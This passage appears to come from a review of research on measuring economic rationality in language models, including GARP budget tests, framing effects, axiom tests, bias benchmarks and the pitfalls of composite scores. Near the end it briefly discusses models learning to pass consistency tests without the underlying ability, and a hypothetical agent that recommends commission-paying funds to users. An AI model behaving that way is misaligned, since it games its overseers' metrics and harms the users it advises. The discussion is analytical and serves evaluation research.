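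Pooling can lower the CCEI even without a framing effect, because it adds comparisons. A run of 25 rounds has 300 pairs of purchases, so two runs, one in each wording, have 600. Pooling them adds 625 pairs with one purchase from each run. The researcher also needs to pool runs of the same wording for comparison. With 20 runs in each wording, there are 190 gain-gain pairs of runs, 190 loss-loss pairs and 400 gain-loss pairs, each covering 50 purchases. Noise lowers the average CCEI in all three groups. If the gain-loss average is lower than both of the others, the wording is probably responsible. An ordinary significance test would be misleading because the pairs share runs. The researcher can instead reshuffle the wording labels among the 40 runs many times and see how often a gap as large appears by chance.

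GARP cannot detect a conflict between two purchases from the same budget. If both use up all the points, they cost the same, and the model may be indifferent between them. The researcher should also report how much the wording changes spending. In the example, the share of points spent on certain rescue falls from 83% to 33% in round 1 and from 88% to 25% in round 2. Simulating agents with a known framing effect would show how large the shift has to be before the pooled CCEI falls. Using more goods would make the test more demanding. Andrews points out that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and fairly few budgets, although richer data are easy to collect from language models.

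No published study seems to have used this design with a language model. The closest are Chen and colleagues' study, which reworded prices, and Wen's, which used specialist roles, but both compared CCEIs between conditions instead of pooling the choices.

Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment is a useful template for the wording half of the design. They wrote four scenarios, each with a safe option and a gamble, and worded each scenario both as a gain and as a loss. They also wrote paraphrases, randomised the order of the options and ran each combination 30 times. All six models chose the safe option less often under the loss wording. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off, to 79 points for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in every run under the gain wording but in only 38% of runs under the loss wording.

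The models could sometimes read short "information cards" about the options before choosing. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most cards contained points against the gamble, which gave the models a reason for caution under either wording, so the smaller gaps don't prove that more information protects against framing. Each scenario offered only one choice between two options, so the results show how far the wording moved the models, but not whether a utility function would fit their choices under either wording.

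### Axioms and biases in small reasoning models

The most thorough attempt to test axioms and biases in the same models is by Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*. They mainly used small open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, and tested four axioms:

- Completeness: the model compares two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then compares them again in the opposite order. It must pick the same one both times.
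- Transitivity: the model makes every pairwise choice within a set of three options. In one set, the options are a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death, and a silence that leads to a death.
- Continuity: the model chooses between $20 for certain and a gamble that pays $30 or $10. As the chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, the model's preference must switch only once.
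- Independence: a model that prefers $30 to $20 must also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 if both gambles otherwise pay $10.

Models that reasoned before answering complied better with the axioms, across families and sizes. But part of this improvement may come from better arithmetic and less sensitivity to position, because some of the tests measure these instead of consistency. The completeness test mostly detects order effects. The continuity and independence prompts include an instruction to maximise money, so a model can calculate the right answers. In the continuity test, for example, the gamble becomes the better choice when the chance of $30 passes 50%. Tak and colleagues also had the models always produce the most probable token, so their scores don't measure how much the answers would vary between runs.

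Because the models without reasoning often failed the axiom tests, the researchers based their main analysis of preferences on one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B.

| Task | What the model decided | Result for Qwen3-4B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Whether to take a sure amount or a gamble worth 5–15% more or less on average | It nearly always chose the higher average |
| Loss aversion | Whether to accept a coin flip with a possible gain and a possible loss, each from $5 to $14 | It showed little loss aversion |
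| Ambiguity | Whether to draw from an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls or from one with an unknown mixture | It strongly preferred the known urn |
| Ownership | The lowest price at which it would sell items such as a mug, and the highest at which it would buy them | It would sell for $5.17 and buy for $7.89 on average |
| Delay | Whether to take a smaller sum sooner or a larger one later | It needed less compensation for longer delays, the reverse of ordinary impatience |

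To measure loss aversion, they fitted the probability that the model accepts a coin flip with gain G and loss L:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁G + β₂L)))

The index of loss aversion is λ = −β₂/β₁. If λ is 2, it takes two extra dollars of possible gain to offset each extra dollar of possible loss. The Qwen3 models had a λ of about 1 with reasoning, which indicates no loss aversion. This is weak evidence that reasoning removed their loss aversion, because several models gave unstable results without reasoning, and in some cases a larger loss made them more likely to accept. Such a model does not seem to process the gamble correctly, so it has no meaningful loss aversion for reasoning to remove.

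Most of the other models also strongly preferred known odds. This preference does not necessarily violate expected utility, because an agent that suspects that the unknown urn holds few winning balls should avoid it. Revealing the inconsistency that Ellsberg described would also require bets on the other colour, but only red wins in this task.

The buying and selling prices are harder to defend. Every model in the study reversed the endowment effect found in people, asking less for an item than it would pay for one. If Qwen3-4B's average prices applied to a single mug, a trader could sell the model the mug for $7.50, buy it back for $5.50, and repeat. When Tak and colleagues presented the item as a gift that somebody else wanted to buy, the model's selling price still stayed well below its buying price. They suggest that models trained to be helpful default to "fair" prices when selling.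 None of the four axiom tests compares a buying price with a selling price, so they could not detect this money pump.

Tak and colleagues also tested how emotions affect these results, which comes close to the crossed design. They either told the model to pretend it felt an emotion or altered its internal activations in a direction associated with that emotion. When prompted to feel fear, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, whatever the payoffs. Yet both methods lowered its compliance with the axioms only modestly. This resembles the pattern of two stable but different preferences. However, the researchers scored each emotional state separately, so the results do not show how much choices pooled across states would contradict each other.

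### Biases as parameters of a utility function

In an earlier study, *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) connected the two kinds of test differently, by describing each bias as a number in a utility function. They fitted these numbers to the choices of models including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, all since replaced. They then compared the results with published estimates for people and with the values for a purely selfish or risk-neutral agent.

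| Game | Utility function | Value without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, with own payoff x and the other player's payoff y | x − a·max(y − x, 0) − b·max(x − y, 0), where a is envy and b is guilt | a = b = 0 |
| Gambles | x^c for a gain of x and −λx^d for a loss of x, multiplied by a weight for the probability | c = d = λ = 1, and weights equal to the probabilities |
| Waiting for money, with delay d | x / (1 + kd), where k measures impatience | No agreed value, because it depends on interest rates |

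Suppose the other player has $10 and offers the model $2. Accepting has a utility of 2 − 6a, where a is the model's envy, and rejecting has a utility of 0. A model that is indifferent between the two has an envy of 1/3.

Before fitting any numbers, Ross and colleagues checked that a model understood the game and answered consistently. In the gambling game, the model compared a gamble with seven sure amounts in one answer. Accepting a sure $50 but rejecting a sure $60 was inconsistent. To pass, a model had to avoid such mistakes in more than 80% of its answers. Of the nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed. Those two and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed the test for the waiting game.

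Neither GPT-4 model distorted the probabilities of gains, and both were less risk-averse over gains than people are. GPT-4 Turbo distorted the probabilities of losses more than people do. All three models that passed the waiting test were more impatient than people. In the ultimatum game, most models accepted lower offers than people would, which implies less envy.

The estimates of guilt are less convincing. The paper calculates guilt as 1 minus the share of the money that the model offers, so a model that offered nothing would have the highest possible guilt. Even with a better formula, a generous offer might reflect fear of rejection rather than concern for the other player.

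Requiring consistency first makes sense because a bias score fitted to erratic choices means little. But it leaves the inconsistent models without a bias score, so these results cannot show whether less consistent models are more biased. A joint study could avoid this problem by reporting every model's consistency alongside a measure of bias that doesn't require a fitted utility function, such as the difference in choice rates between two wordings of the same question.

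### Six domains in 20 models

*Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with a much wider range of tests, which lets researchers compare different kinds of rationality across models. It uses questionnaires, reasoning problems and games, and covers 20 models, from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5.

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | Main results |
|---|---|---|
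| Psychology | Self-reflection, control of emotions, enjoyment of hard thinking | Most models rated themselves above people on self-reflection, but the advanced ones rated themselves lower on suppressing emotion |
| Cognitive science | Logic, scientific reasoning, hindsight bias | Advanced models beat people on several tests but did worse in inductive, deductive and causal reasoning |
| Decision-making | Decision styles, base-rate neglect, framing | GPT-4o, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V2.5 and the two larger Qwen models had fewer biases than people on most tests |
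| Economics | Attitudes to risk, overconfidence, sunk costs | Models were far more concerned than people about moral and health risks |
| Game theory | Auctions, one-shot and repeated games | Only Google's text-bison scored higher than people, at 0.78 against 0.72 |
| Collective rationality | Cooperation, decisions by groups of models | Almost all the models got more efficient results than people in games that reward cooperation |

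The domain scores were mostly positively correlated across models. The clearest exception was emotional control, a part of the psychology domain, which correlated much less with the rest. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the scores generally correlate because tests in different domains overlap and because all the tests draw on basic abilities such as reasoning. Larger models generally scored higher, which fits the second explanation.

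Later tests of reasoning models complicate this explanation. In cognitive science, OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4o (0.77 against 0.68), but DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly lower than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3 (0.75 against 0.79). People scored 0.58.

These correlations provide little evidence on whether consistency goes with low bias, because the benchmark does not include budget choices, preference cycles or Dutch books. Some of its scores are also based on self-description, such as the model's ratings of statements about how often it examines its feelings, which are weak evidence of how it decides. Some domains reward opposite behaviour. A model that always cooperates loses points in the game theory domain, where defection is the equilibrium of a finite Prisoner's Dilemma, but gains them in the collective domain, where the game has no fixed end.

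### Whether people have a single rationality trait

Research on people offers at most weak support for a single trait behind good scores on different tests of rationality. Psychologists look for such a trait, which they call a factor, by checking whether people who do well on one test also do well on others. Unreliable tests make this difficult:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

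Suppose the CCEI has a reliability of 0.5, about what Nitsch and colleagues found, and a bias test has a reliability of 0.6. Even if both measured the same trait, their scores would correlate at only 0.55. A true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.22.

In *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, Berthet and de Gardelle (2023) reviewed 108 studies of individual differences, covering 41 biases. They found that some biases still lacked reliable measures, and left open whether rationality has one factor or several. Zhou and colleagues cite two studies on this question. Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015) reported evidence against a single factor, while Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2022) found some evidence for a weak one, mostly explained by numeracy and a disposition towards open-minded thinking. Differences in test format may also hide a common factor. According to *Measuring Individual Differences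 in Decision Biases*, bias tasks vary greatly in format because researchers developed them independently.

The relationship with general ability is also uncertain. *Overemphasized "g"* describes the argument that intelligent people are about as prone to cognitive biases as others. However, *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* cites several studies in which people who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test were less prone to the conjunction fallacy and base-rate neglect. In a typical question on that test, lily pads double in area every day and cover a lake in 48 days, and the test-taker has to say when they covered half of it. The correct answer is 47 days, but 24 is tempting. Since the test itself measures resistance to a tempting mistake, it may correlate with other biases partly because it measures some of the same thing.

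Evidence on GARP is more limited. In *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger*, people did several tasks both hungry and not hungry. Their inconsistency in budget choices, measured by the Varian index, a relative of the CCEI, correlated at 0.43 between the two conditions. Its correlations with willingness to take risks ranged from −0.06 to 0.35, and with willingness to accept ultimatum game offers from −0.13 to 0.21. Only one of these 16 correlations was statistically significant. We would expect this if inconsistency is separate from taste, since a consistent person can be bold or cautious. But liking risk is a preference, not a bias, so the study does not show whether people who violate GARP are also more prone to framing or anchoring.

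### Why a factor across models may mislead

A factor found across language models would be harder to interpret than one found across people, because models differ so much in general capability. Suppose ten small models average 60 points on both a consistency test and a bias test, and ten large ones average 90 on both. Within each group, the two scores are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 5, but across all 20 models they correlate at 0.9. A researcher could easily mistake this correlation for a rationality factor, even though consistency scores would not help predict bias scores among the large models.

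Comparing models of similar size, or adjusting for their scores on a general exam such as MMLU, would reduce this problem. But capability is unlikely to explain everything. Ajayi and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was about as consistent as GPT-5.4 on their ladders, and Malberg and colleagues found that more capable models were not clearly less biased.

Shared training can also produce a factor. When Ge and colleagues compared the choices of leading models, they found one cluster of reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and another of conversational models such as GPT-4.1. The choices of any two models correlated above 0.8 within a cluster, but typically at 0.6 or less between clusters. Across these models, those that maximise expected payoff also tend to be insensitive to framing, but perhaps only because one group received more training in mathematical reasoning.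 Developers also train some models on the outputs of others. For example, Zhou and colleagues' additional tests included a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

Related models provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose a researcher tests 24 models, four from each of six families, and 80% of the variation in scores is between families. For estimating an average, the sample provides about as much information as 24 / (1 + 3 × 0.8), or 7, independent models. With 24 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.5 between consistency and bias scores would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.75. With seven, the interval would be roughly −0.41 to 0.91, too wide to show whether the correlation is positive. At least 14 of the 20 models in *Rationality Check!* come from three families: five from OpenAI, six based on Llama and three from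 Qwen.

Changing one property of a single model and measuring the other avoids the need for a large sample. Buchanan and Foster partly did this when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk preference, which also removed much of its position bias, though the training examples may have taught it both directly. A stricter experiment would train a model to satisfy GARP using only the gain wording, then give it the same budgets in the loss wording. If its pooled CCEI also rose, the training would have made its choices less sensitive to wording as well as more consistent.

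## What is lost when the tests become one score

Someone choosing a model for her business may not want to compare a CCEI, an arbitrage profit, a payoff shortfall and 30 bias scores. A composite score replaces them with one number. To calculate it, a researcher puts every result on a common scale and takes a weighted average. The choice of scales and weights can change which model ranks first.

### Scales that do not match

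A CCEI of 0.95 means that budgets have to shrink by 5% before the violations of GARP disappear, while a bias rate of 5% means that an irrelevant detail changes one answer in 20. Both might pass for "95% rational", but they measure different faults, and neither number shows how serious one fault is compared with the other.

Suppose a researcher tests two models, and an agent that chooses at random, with these invented results:

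| | Model X | Model Y | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Answers that stay the same when the wording changes | 80% | 95% | 50% |
| Plain average | 0.875 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Average after rescaling (random = 0, perfect = 1) | 0.717 | 0.70 | 0 |

The plain average favours Y, and the rescaled average favours X. Rescaling seems fairer because an agent choosing at random can get a CCEI of 0.70 in this example, but the random agent's score depends on the budgets. If it had scored 0.50 on a different set of budgets, and X and Y had kept their scores, Y would lead on the rescaled average too, by 0.80 to 0.75.

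Weighting the tests equally needs as much justification as any other weighting, and it doesn't give them equal influence. A test on which every model gets the same score has no effect on how the models rank, while one with widely spread scores can determine the ranking almost by itself.

### A reversal in published results

Buchanan and Foster reported their six indices of consistency separately. The table averages them for two of the twelve models.

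| Index | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.902 | 0.998 |
| Reflexivity | 0.836 | 0.009 |
| Continuity | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| IIA | 0.920 | 0.301 |
| Average of all six | 0.942 | 0.718 |
| Average without reflexivity and IIA | 0.974 | 0.9995 |

Combining all six indices puts Llama 3.1 8B first among the twelve models and GPT-4o tenth. Removing reflexivity and IIA puts GPT-4o second and Llama tenth. Removing only one of those two indices would still leave Llama ahead of GPT-4o. If the other four indices shared the remaining weight equally, GPT-4o would rank above Llama only when reflexivity and IIA together had less than 3.4% of the total weight.

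There is a case for leaving out the reflexivity and IIA tests, because a reflexivity failure has no economic consequence and a low IIA score may reflect only a tiny change in choices. But an option's position also decided some close choices between different portfolios, and a user might well care about that.

The average of the remaining four is not a much better measure of rationality. All twelve models scored 1.000 for monotonicity and continuity, so these indices raise every average equally without changing the order. Nearly all of GPT-4o's lead over Llama comes from completeness, because Llama gave about 10% of its probability to tokens other than "A" and "B". Buchanan and Foster mention that some models tend to begin answers with formatting marks, so formatting may explain part of this gap.

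The average of all six may also count one fault twice. Models that failed reflexivity badly tended to fail IIA badly too, and Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position contributes to both failures. Treating the two indices as a single test would narrow Llama's lead over GPT-4o from 0.22 to 0.12.

Double counting is harder to notice in a large benchmark. Raman and colleagues used STEER-ME, the test of microeconomic reasoning, to compare questions with exponents to simpler versions without them. Models that were better at exponents lost less accuracy on the versions with exponents (a correlation of 0.77). One weakness in mathematics can therefore lower a model's scores for many supposedly separate economic skills.

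### Whether weak preferences raise the score

The reflexivity and IIA indices both depend on gaps between token scores, so anything that shrinks the gaps raises the indices. If a developer made all of GPT-4o's preferences between labels ten times weaker, an option that it now picks in 99.3% of runs would fall to 62%. Monotonicity, transitivity and continuity would not change, because they depend only on which option the model favours. But assuming every menu has the gap that the average score implies, reflexivity would rise from 0.009 to about 0.74 and IIA from 0.301 to about 0.91. The composite would rise from 0.718 to 0.94, level with Llama's, even though the model's choices would be much closer to random.

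The published estimates partly fit this explanation. Buchanan and Foster estimated how strongly each model responds to differences between portfolios. Llama 3.1 8B had the weakest response, at 0.039, compared with 0.381 for GPT-4o. Across the twelve models, strength of response has a rank correlation of −0.80 with the reflexivity score and −0.58 with the IIA score.

Ministral 3 8B had the second-weakest response to the portfolios, at 0.098, and scored only 0.088 for reflexivity. Gemma 2 9B responded more strongly, at 0.249, and scored 0.797. A model's choices can depend little on a portfolio's merits and still depend strongly on its label. Presenting the figures in a compact format raised Ministral's reflexivity to 0.725 without weakening its response to the portfolios. It also reversed the two models' ranking on the six-index average. Gemma 2 led by 0.85 to 0.82 under the main wording, but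 Ministral led by 0.91 to 0.79 under the compact wording.

Fine-tuning gives clearer evidence, because it changes the strength of preference within one model. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have preference strengths of 1, 2 and 4. IIA fell by almost half as the strength rose, but reflexivity stayed above 0.99. Weak preferences therefore help a model pass the IIA test, but reflexivity depends mainly on whether the model favours a label. Strong preferences don't rule out good scores, since the version with a strength of 1 responded about 26 times as strongly as the original model and scored higher on both indices.

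### Disputed norms and costly failures

A composite score also requires deciding which result on each test counts as more rational. This is difficult when economists disagree about the norm, or when the choice being tested is a matter of taste. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* includes a public goods game, in which players either keep tokens or contribute them to a fund that benefits everyone. The benchmark scores a model as more rational the more tokens it keeps, so a generous model loses points, even though a rational agent can care about other people. The benchmark's economics domain also includes scores for attitudes to risk, which expected utility theory leaves to the agent.

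Even when everyone agrees on the norms, an agent with a good average score can still fail in a costly way. Suppose two purchasing agents each place 1,000 orders a month. Misleading product descriptions change 5% of agent P's orders and 20% of agent Q's, and each changed order costs $2. In one order out of 1,000, agent P also buys a hundred times the right quantity, which costs $5,000, but agent Q never makes this mistake.

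| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Orders unaffected by descriptions | 95% | 80% |
| Orders with a sensible quantity | 99.9% | 100% |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Expected monthly loss | $5,100 | $400 |

Agent P has the better average but loses almost 13 times as much money. A short test would probably miss the problem, because the researcher would have to run about 3,000 orders to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000.

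### STEER and its report cards

In *STEER*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid imposing one scoring rule on everybody. They divided economic rationality into 64 "elements", specific abilities that a test can check against a right answer, and grouped them into four settings.

| Setting | Examples of elements |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Arithmetic, Bayes' rule, logic, recognising another person's false belief |
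| Decisions by a single agent | Transitivity, maximising expected utility, ignoring sunk costs |
| Decisions that involve other agents | Avoiding dominated strategies, finding a Nash equilibrium |
| Decisions on behalf of others | Applying voting rules, dividing goods fairly, choosing an auction |

The researchers wrote instructions and example questions for 49 of the elements, and GPT-4 Turbo used them to produce 24,500 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered subjects such as job offers and medical devices, and the researchers assigned them difficulty grades up to 13. Two people checked a tenth of the questions and judged 98.5% of that sample valid. One question compares a job that pays $82,500 with one that pays $75,000 plus a 50% chance of a $20,000 bonus, and asks which has the higher expected salary. The right answer is the job with the bonus, at $85,000.

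Raman and colleagues tested 14 models, from Llama 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, all since replaced. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing. These were the three best results over the whole benchmark:

| Model | Correct answers | Score adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.6% | 0.330 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.7% | 0.307 |
| Llama-2 70B | 41.7% | 0.290 |

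Adjusting for guessing cuts GPT-3.5 Turbo's average lead over Llama-2 from 20 percentage points to almost nothing. The published formula subtracts the accuracy of guessing from the model's accuracy, then divides by the accuracy of guessing, so a perfect score on four-option questions would be 3. But Raman and colleagues give the maximum as 1 and say GPT-4 Turbo closes a third of the gap between guessing and perfect answers, which fits dividing by 1 minus the accuracy of guessing. If they used that formula, it enlarges any lead on a single test, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have trailed on some tests, or the two averages must weight the tests differently. Readers who saw only one average would get a very different impression of the two models depending on which one it was.

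GPT-4 Turbo's performance also varied widely around its average of 0.330. It closed three-quarters of the gap between guessing and a perfect score on the easiest questions, but did about as well as guessing on questions at grade 9 and above. It maximised expected utility least well in questions about medical treatments. When it explained its reasoning, its score for avoiding the certainty effect, an excessive attraction to guaranteed gains, rose from 0.079 to 0.508.

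Separate scores revealed a flaw in the benchmark that an overall average would have hidden. Raman and colleagues mapped which elements depend on simpler ones and found that models generally did worse on an advanced element than on those it builds on. The exception was that models were better at finding a Nash equilibrium than at repeatedly deleting dominated strategies, a supposedly simpler skill. The researchers concluded that their equilibrium questions included too few games that players can solve by deleting dominated strategies.

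STEER's main output is a report card, for which the user chooses the elements, subjects, grades and measure of accuracy. In the published example, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.429 on questions from grades 2 to 8 with one worked example in the prompt, compared with 0.307 on the whole benchmark without examples. *Rationality Report Cards*, a 2024 preprint by Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, also lets the user reverse the direction of a test. By default, the right answers assume risk neutrality, but a user who wants a cautious adviser can reward caution, and a researcher who wants a realistic stand-in for people can reward human biases.

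Raman and colleagues extended the benchmark to competitive markets with STEER-ME. They called choosing a single overall score "far from straightforward" and reported several measures of accuracy, calibration and robustness. An average would have been especially misleading because, for reasons of time and cost, the models took different sets of tests. Four commercial models were tested on 35 elements, the open models on 20, and o1-preview on 13. There seem to be no published STEER or STEER-ME results for the models that have since replaced these.

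### Whether users can set the weights

Letting users choose the rubric works well when norms are disputed. Someone who knows she dislikes risk can score caution positively, and nobody has to settle whether caution is rational in general.

Letting users set the weights does not solve the weighting problem, because each user must then decide how much a framing effect matters compared with a mistake in an auction. That requires knowing how often each situation will arise and how much harm a mistake would do, and few users know either. Many will keep the default weights, which depend on how the researchers divided up the subject. The preprint lists 18 elements of decisions by a single agent and 15 of decisions on behalf of others. If every element were tested and counted equally, voting rules and auctions would have almost as much weight as individual choice, even for a user who only wants help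 with her savings.

A company can also choose a rubric under which its own model wins. A published score therefore needs to come with its rubric, and preferably with the change in weights that would reverse the ranking. For Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, for example, a reader could then judge whether reflexivity and IIA deserve more than 3.4% of the weight.

### Profiles, minimum standards and money

The simplest alternative to a composite is to publish all the scores. This loses no information, but it often leaves the reader without a ranking. One model is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. In Buchanan and Foster's table, only 10 of the 66 pairs of models meet this condition.

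A minimum standard on each test prevents a high score in one area from making up for a failure in another. But the result depends on the thresholds and on which tests count. Only Llama 3.1 8B scores at least 0.80 on all six of Buchanan and Foster's indices, and no model scores at least 0.95 on all six. If the standard is 0.95 on only completeness, monotonicity and transitivity, nine models pass, including GPT-4o, but Llama 3.1 8B fails. Minimum standards make most sense when something outside the tests justifies the threshold, such as the largest loss a user can afford.

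Measuring the money lost in a specified use solves several problems at once. Dollars are a common unit, and the use determines how much each fault matters. A fault that shows up in two tests is counted once, as the money it loses the user. In the purchasing example, Q is the better agent because its expected loss is lower, so there is no need to debate weights.

However, the answer applies only to that use. Agent P might be the better choice for a company whose software rejects unusually large orders. The estimate may also depend on how many people will try to exploit the agent, which is hard to predict. And some harms, such as a breach of trust, have no obvious price. Still, expected loss is probably the most useful single number for a company deciding whether to deploy a particular agent.

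### Ranking models by vote

A researcher can avoid the problem of units by treating each test as a voter that ranks the models. In a Borda count, the last-placed model on a test gets no points, the next gets one, and so on. Copeland's method compares the models in pairs and gives a point for each win and half a point for each tie. Both rules appear in STEER as skills for a model to demonstrate.

Three of Buchanan and Foster's models all scored 1.000 for completeness, continuity and monotonicity, so only the other three tests distinguish them.

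| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

Qwen beats GPT-4o mini on reflexivity and IIA. GPT-4o mini beats Gemini on reflexivity and transitivity. Gemini beats Qwen on transitivity and IIA. If each test counts as one vote, majority voting ranks the models in a circle, and both the Borda count and Copeland's method give a three-way tie. Voting also ignores the size of each win, so Qwen's tiny lead over GPT-4o mini on reflexivity counts as much as Gemini's large lead over GPT-4o mini on IIA.

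A Borda count can also depend on which other models are included. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o each win two of the four tests on which they differ, so they tie when only those two are compared. If Gemma 2 9B is added, Llama leads GPT-4o by 5 points to 4 on those tests. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 is added instead, GPT-4o leads by 4.5 to 4.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids all such problems. With three or more models, no rule can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of test rankings:

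- It always produces a complete and transitive overall ranking.
- It places one model above another whenever every test does.
- The order of any two models depends only on how the tests rank those two.
- No single test dictates the result.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings. Averages of scores can meet all four conditions if the scores are comparable across tests, but that brings back the problem of units.

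### The case for a single score

A buyer has to pick one model, so she will make trade-offs between tests even without a composite score. A published formula at least lets others criticize those trade-offs. A single score is also convenient for a company that tests every new version of its model, because a sudden fall is a clear reason to investigate. But the composite can stay steady while one test score rises and another falls. The company also has to keep the tests and weights fixed to compare versions, which becomes a problem once most models reach the maximum score and it needs harder tests.

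Training provides a stronger argument for a single score, because an optimiser needs one quantity to improve. Andrews proposes three penalties for inconsistency: the arbitrage profit for probabilities, 1 minus the CCEI for purchases, and a similar penalty for choices that no single belief and concave utility function can explain. A developer can report them separately or add them to the other training objectives. If every weight is positive, the weighted sum of the penalties is zero only when each penalty is zero, so the weights matter only for a model with faults. For such a model, they determine which faults training reduces most.

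Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning is an example of this trade-off. Their earlier training aimed mainly at a target attitude to risk. A later version added several penalties, including ones for position effects and for changes caused by a third option, and the researchers chose the weights. For the more risk-averse of their two targets, the average of the six indices rose from 0.930 to 0.956, mostly because IIA rose from 0.587 to 0.800. But transitivity fell from 0.999 to 0.958, and five of the 120 scored sets of three portfolios now formed a cycle. A developer watching only the average would see an improvement and miss the cycles, which a trader can exploit.

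### When consistency becomes the target

Training for consistency can produce skills that carry over to other tasks. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues, who trained language models to imitate the predictions of a program that follows Bayes' rule. The models improved, and the gains extended to new tasks.

A score may become less informative once a developer trains a model to raise it, because the model may learn to do well on the test without gaining the ability it is meant to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Raman and colleagues designed STEER-ME to generate fresh questions partly for this reason, and Andrews suggests using a second model to look for new choice problems that expose remaining inconsistencies.

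New questions prevent a model from memorising answers, but it can still learn a rule that ignores what the questions are about, such as spending half its income on each good or answering 50% to every question. A developer therefore also needs tests with right answers, or evidence that the model responds to what the options are.

A model that passes every consistency test for good reasons may still have a bad objective, which is why Andrews recommends consistency penalties only alongside other training signals and evaluations. Suppose a financial agent recommends the fund that suits the user in 40% of cases and the fund that pays its developer a commission in the other 60%. If each bad recommendation costs the user $100, she loses $60 per recommendation on average. The agent could avoid a penalty for inconsistency equally well by always recommending the suitable fund, which would reduce her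 average loss to zero, or by always recommending the other one, which would raise it to $100.
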